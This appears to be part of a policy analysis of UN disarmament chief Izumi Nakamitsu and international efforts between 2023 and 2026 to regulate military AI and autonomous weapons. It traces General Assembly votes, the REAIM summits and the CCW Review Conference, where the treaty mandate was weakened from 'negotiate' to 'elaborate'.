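Targeting advice is the hardest of these to reconcile with Nakamitsu's demand for human judgement and control in the use of force. An officer who approves a target is formally in control, but if software proposes 100 targets during an eight-hour shift, the officer has less than five minutes for each, including checking for civilians. Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that decision-support systems could generate large numbers of targeting decisions that violate humanitarian law (Deeb, 2026, *U.N. urges responsible AI use and safeguards against autonomous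 weapons*). A ban on autonomous weapons would not stop this, because a person still approves each strike.

UN work on this wider field began with resolution 79/239, which the General Assembly adopted on 24 December 2024 at the initiative of the Netherlands and South Korea. The resolution led to a report by the Secretary-General in June 2025, for which states, companies, academics and civil society groups submitted views, according to the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C80*. The report covered opportunities and challenges, existing and emerging proposals for rules, and possible next steps. IPS notes that the 2024 resolution did not refer to nuclear weapons, which the separate text on nuclear command addressed a year later.

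In 2025 the Netherlands and South Korea proposed a follow-up, resolution 80/58, which included three days of informal talks in Geneva. The Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, which had supported the 2024 resolution, joined Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi in voting against. In its *Explanation of vote*, the US delegation said it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" and preferred to discuss the subject outside the UN. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, connects the US opposition with President Trump's aim of global dominance in AI.

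The objection was out of proportion to the text, which provided for three days of talks and a summary. But the US delegation was worried about where such talks might lead, and the sponsors did want further steps.

Nakamitsu's office, UNODA, organised the meeting of 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls it the first such gathering under UN auspices. UNODA also had to give the First Committee a written factual summary that autumn, in which its staff could record every proposal but had no mandate to recommend any.

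### The UN initiative of October 2026

On 20 October 2026 the Associated Press reported that the UN was starting an initiative on military AI (ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026). The report attributes the initiative to UNIDIR, which is autonomous, and Geiss presented it to the press, so it should not be credited to Nakamitsu, although her office and UNIDIR often work together.

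UNIDIR had set up a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security that summer. The new forum, due to open on 22 October, was to bring together governments, companies, academics and civil society. The centre also planned voluntary guidelines for industry and work on armed groups, which Geiss said already use AI for planning and logistics. He was vague about what the forum would do. The Associated Press called it the first international forum for key players on the issue, which seems inconsistent with the June meeting and several earlier summits outside the UN.

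Geiss said the UN research centre had received money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The United States and Russia contributed even though both had voted against the three days of talks in Geneva on the same subject. They probably see little risk in funding the centre, because a research institute cannot start treaty negotiations.

### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea, which sponsored the UN resolutions, also started the earlier summits, known as REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). These took place in The Hague in February 2023, Seoul in September 2024, and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Companies and researchers attend alongside governments, and the resulting documents are not binding. Nakamitsu can address the summits as a guest, but her office does not run them.

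REAIM lets willing governments work out practical guidance without waiting for everyone else, and the sponsors can then take the ideas to the UN, where all 193 member states have a say. But the largest military powers have given it little support. About 60 governments endorsed the Seoul document, including the United States but not China. In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the final text, and both the United States and China declined. The United States declined even though the talks were outside the UN, so the choice of forum can't have been its only objection.

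### Civilian AI, biology and cyberattacks

In October 2025, Nakamitsu worried about technologies with both civilian and military uses, of which AI is an extreme example. Software that steers a delivery drone around trees could also guide an armed drone, even if its programmers never thought about weapons.

Her office has tried to reach such people early through a programme on responsible innovation in AI, run with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and with European Union funding. The programme teaches students and young engineers to consider how others could misuse civilian research. It costs little and needs no agreement between states, but it relies on individuals who may have no say over what their employer sells. UNIDIR's planned guidelines, which would also be voluntary, address the companies themselves because, as Geiss put it, their design decisions determine whether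 military systems are reliable and predictable.

The Secretary-General's annual reports on science and technology cover AI, biology and cyber operations. These fields overlap. For example, an AI model that helps a laboratory design a vaccine might also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors to look for such work, only a small support unit within Nakamitsu's office.

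In a cyberattack, an intruder might use AI to find weaknesses in a network, or might corrupt an AI model that a military relies on, including one in nuclear command. States have made more progress on cybersecurity than on military AI. In July 2025 a UN working group open to all members adopted its final report by consensus, recognising AI security as a threat for the first time. Its chair, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, told the First Committee that states had also agreed on a permanent forum and that around 120 had joined a directory of contacts for cyber incidents, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 18th plenary meeting* (2025). Russia and the United States accepted all this, perhaps because the norms are voluntary.

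### Who briefs the Security Council

Guterres, not Nakamitsu, has been the UN's main speaker on AI in the Security Council. He spoke at its first meeting on the subject in July 2023 and again in December 2024. On 24 September 2025 he told members that "Humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm", a line Klare quotes in his 2025 article. In the debate on technology and conflict on 24 November 2026, he repeated his call for negotiations on autonomous weapons and warned of disinformation and an uncontrolled technological race.

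Nakamitsu's own briefings to the Council have been on subjects other than AI, such as Syria's chemical weapons. The briefing closest to AI was in June 2021, when she opened the Council's first formal debate on cyber threats.

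## The attempt to get a treaty by 2026

Guterres set the 2026 deadline in July 2023, in a policy brief called *A New Agenda for Peace*. In October he repeated it in a joint appeal with Spoljaric of the ICRC, which asked world leaders to launch negotiations on a binding instrument and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026", according to Northeast Herald's *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Nakamitsu's role over the next three years was mostly to pass this demand on to governments, often by video.

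Some governments had started before Guterres did. In February 2023 Costa Rica hosted a conference in Belén, where more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states called for urgent negotiations on a treaty. Caribbean states met again in Trinidad and Tobago that September, the Philippines held an Asia-Pacific meeting in Manila in December, and West African states met in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024. National governments, not Nakamitsu's office, convened these meetings, which gave a say to states that have few diplomats in Geneva or do not belong to the CCW.

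Austria then invited every state to Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024, and more than 140 sent delegations. Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, said this was the present generation's "Oppenheimer moment". Austria wrote the concluding summary itself, so it could firmly state the need for legal rules without committing anyone who attended. It sent the summary to Guterres, who was preparing a report on autonomous weapons.

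### The votes in New York

The General Assembly had requested that report in December 2023 in resolution 78/241, its first on autonomous weapons. The vote was 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026). In the report, published in the summer of 2024, Guterres repeated the 2026 target and warned that "time is running out". Stop Killer Robots reminded governments of this that winter.

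The Pact for the Future, a broad declaration that the Assembly adopted in September 2024, was much more cautious. Nearly every government had to accept its wording, which left out both the treaty and the deadline. States instead undertook to press ahead with their discussions in Geneva and to aim for an instrument "without prejudging its nature". That phrase came from the mandate of the Group of Governmental Experts. In den Bosch, the Group's chair, read it out again at the last session and added "Nothing less, but also nothing more", according to a United Nations (2026) transcript.

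That autumn 161 states supported a second resolution on autonomous weapons, which led to informal consultations in New York in May 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists separate sessions on legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions. The consultations were open to all UN members but had no power to negotiate. Nakamitsu's deputy gave the welcoming remarks.

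In 2025 the First Committee adopted a third resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. According to Stop Killer Robots, Austria and 30 co-sponsors put it forward, and it "notes" Guterres's calls to start negotiating a treaty. A government can note a call without agreeing with it, so the 156 votes can't all be counted as support for a treaty. The headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a better figure, counted midway through the November 2026 conference in Geneva. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, since not all UN members belong to the CCW, but support for a treaty was clearly narrower than the votes suggest.

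Even so, supporters of the 2025 text outnumbered its opponents by 31 to 1. In the CCW, any one of the 128 parties could have blocked the same text. In October 2026 the First Committee went further, voting 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The United States had voted for the 2023 resolution. All five except North Korea are parties to the CCW, so any of those four could block negotiations there.

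### Three years of preparation in Geneva

The Group of Governmental Experts had ten meeting days a year from 2024 to 2026, or about six working weeks. Under its mandate, reproduced in a UNODA (2025) document, it was to finish "preferably before the end of 2025", but it did not.

The CCW spent much of its time on procedure. In a video message to the annual meeting of the parties in November 2024, Nakamitsu stressed what they could do to prevent further suffering. Delegates then spent most of the first day trying to confirm the rules of procedure, according to Reaching Critical Will. The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, was supposed to supply a president for the 2026 Review Conference but had no candidate, and Switzerland's ambassador, Julien Thöni, became the nominee only in June 2026.

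In den Bosch had conceded by then that states would realistically miss the deadline, according to Al-Monitor (2026). He also pointed out that the deadline was outside his Group's remit. Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal anyway on 25 August, warning that failing to act quickly and decisively "will cost lives". At the Group's last session, which ended in the early hours of 5 September, a record number of states supported negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch.

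Nakamitsu made her most direct request a few days later, in a video message to the committee preparing the Review Conference (transcript in United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, 2026). She cited Guterres and Spoljaric's view that the conference offered "the clearest path available" for states to move to negotiations on a treaty, and added, "I urge you to seize this opportunity." Soon afterwards, Russia's delegate accepted the rules of procedure only on the understanding that non-governmental organisations would keep to their specialities and not accuse any state of anything.

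### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the conference's committee on autonomous weapons, circulated a draft mandate on 23 October. It gave states 15 negotiating days in 2027 and 15 more in 2028 to complete a draft protocol, a treaty attached to the CCW. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that a group of seven countries had wanted to finish in 25 days, all in 2027.

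The conference opened on 16 November with a video message from Guterres, who asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Russia blocked the agenda the same day, and the drafting later moved to private meetings. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account and openly favours a treaty. The table traces the wording as he reports it.

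| Stage | What states would do |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday 19 November, evening | "Negotiate", or else "consider and formulate"; a "protocol", or else an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday, afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Work on a protocol; then on an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol; then on one without that presumption |
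| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. Løvold also blames the United States for weakening the text, but does not say which words it changed. A Swiss news report excerpted by Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, lists the United States among the opponents of a specific mandate to negotiate a ban. Outsiders could not watch the talks, so the sequence of drafts is better established than who was responsible for each change.

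NPR's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports that states will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but have not committed to binding rules. Løvold writes that a later CCW meeting could still adopt the result as a binding protocol, which would again require consensus.

The new mandate is slightly stronger than the old one, under which the Group could only formulate "elements" of an instrument. The verb "elaborate" doesn't rule out a treaty either. In 2019, on Russia's initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which the Assembly adopted in 2024. But the cybercrime mandate specified a convention from the start, so losing the word "protocol" was probably a bigger setback for the treaty's supporters than losing "negotiate".

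Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the outcome "a significant step forward". *U.N.-Sponsored Talks on Killer Robots Rules Achieve No Result* (Pearl, 2026) reported that Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign against nuclear weapons that won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize, thought it fell short even of what many states had described that week as the bare minimum. Nakamitsu urged states to start work on regulation immediately, according to the summary of an Associated Press story in KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Her own staff will have to support the process, so she could hardly have dismissed it.

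### Can rivals still agree?

Nakamitsu thinks multilateral talks can make progress even when the great powers are at odds. In her September message she said multilateralism was "under considerable strain" and treated this as a reason for more dialogue and compromise. She said the CCW's strength had always rested on states' willingness to work constructively and bridge their differences.

Past agreements give her some support. States concluded the CCW in 1980, when relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were poor. In 1995 they added a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people, before such weapons were common on battlefields. Russia and the United States both accepted the UN's 2025 report on cybersecurity.

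But the cybersecurity norms are voluntary, and armies could give up blinding lasers without losing much. Autonomous drones are harder to give up because armies at war want them now. Pearl describes a New York Times investigation of a Russian drone that was believed to be choosing its own targets in Ukraine last summer and may have killed three people. The CCW's newest protocol dates from 2003. The November result fits a pattern in which rivals agree to keep talking but put off any limit on a weapon they want.

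### Relations with Stop Killer Robots

Stop Killer Robots has campaigned for a treaty since 2013. Nakamitsu's public position is close to the campaign's, and the two are useful to each other. The campaign quotes Guterres's reports and deadline to governments, and Nakamitsu's office runs the Geneva meetings that the campaign attends as an observer. Russia's conditions on observers therefore affect the campaign directly, and her staff have no authority to overrule those conditions.

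But their jobs lead them to give different advice. Before the Review Conference, the campaign wanted a one-year deadline and said that talks aimed at anything less than a protocol would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject", as Løvold reported in October. States have now agreed to talks of roughly that kind, and Nakamitsu wants the talks to begin at once. She might still have some sympathy with the campaign's complaint about waste, because UNODA is short of money and staff.

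### Criticisms and replies

Critics of the November outcome mostly blamed Russia, the United States and the consensus rule. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called it "an empty agreement", and Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, said it cast doubt on whether the negotiating framework was viable. Neither they nor Fihn criticised Nakamitsu by name in the remarks that Løvold and Pearl quote. They objected to the UN's approach, so their criticism applies to her only as far as she promoted it.

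In September, she directed states to the CCW, although Russia and the United States had already shown that they did not want a treaty there. In her defence, she does not choose the forum, and telling the parties to give up two months before they met would have made failure certain. That defence has been weaker since November, when states tried the route she recommended and the same two governments blocked it.

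The UN also had no way to penalise a state for missing the 2026 deadline. If it is missed, governments may even conclude that missing UN deadlines has no consequences. But supporters needed something to organise around, and a deadline is easy to set. Both October proposals and the final mandate had fixed end dates, though there is no way to tell whether states would have included them without Guterres's example.

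Some campaigners want stronger wording than Nakamitsu has used. She reports to Guterres, which partly explains her wording, but another senior UN official has gone further. On 13 November, Volker Türk, the High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people, Global Issues reported. Nakamitsu did not ask for a separate ban on these weapons in her March message. However, Türk's office exists to speak up for human rights, while hers has to keep the trust of every delegation, including those that oppose a treaty.

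Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* objects that the debate has become a choice between a binding treaty and nothing. States agreed on non-binding guiding principles in 2019, and practical measures such as shared testing standards would not have to wait for a treaty. This seems right, but the United States also refused to endorse the non-binding text at the REAIM summit in February 2026, so giving up on a treaty would not necessarily win over the most important governments.

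### Where a treaty could come from now

The CCW has until 2028 to reach a result. Russia, the United States and Israel are all taking part, and each can refuse that result. Hesitant governments can also cite the talks as a respectable reason to put off every other option for two years.

The General Assembly could open negotiations itself, as it did for nuclear weapons in December 2016, by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions. If the 98 states that the campaign counted in Geneva all voted for a similar mandate on autonomous weapons, it would pass even under a two-thirds rule unless more than 49 states voted against it. Only five states opposed the milder text in October 2026. A negotiating mandate would attract more opposition, though, since US allies that were willing to support a request to the CCW might not want to defy Washington over a treaty. The conference would also need funding.

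Willing states could instead negotiate outside the UN, as they did over landmines. When the CCW produced only partial restrictions in 1996, Canada invited other governments to write a ban, and they finished it in under a year. In an August paper, Stop Killer Robots (2026) argued that states that still value international law must go ahead if others refuse. It also wanted a negotiating conference open to all states, including those outside the CCW. Nakamitsu's office would probably have little part in talks outside the UN.

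China, Russia and the United States never joined the landmine treaty, yet more than 160 states did, and many of them destroyed their stockpiles. A treaty on autonomous weapons could work similarly, by making the weapons harder to buy, sell and justify. But several European countries have recently left the landmine treaty because they feel threatened by Russia, which isn't bound by it. Governments near a hostile army that uses autonomous drones would have the same worry before signing a treaty on autonomous weapons.
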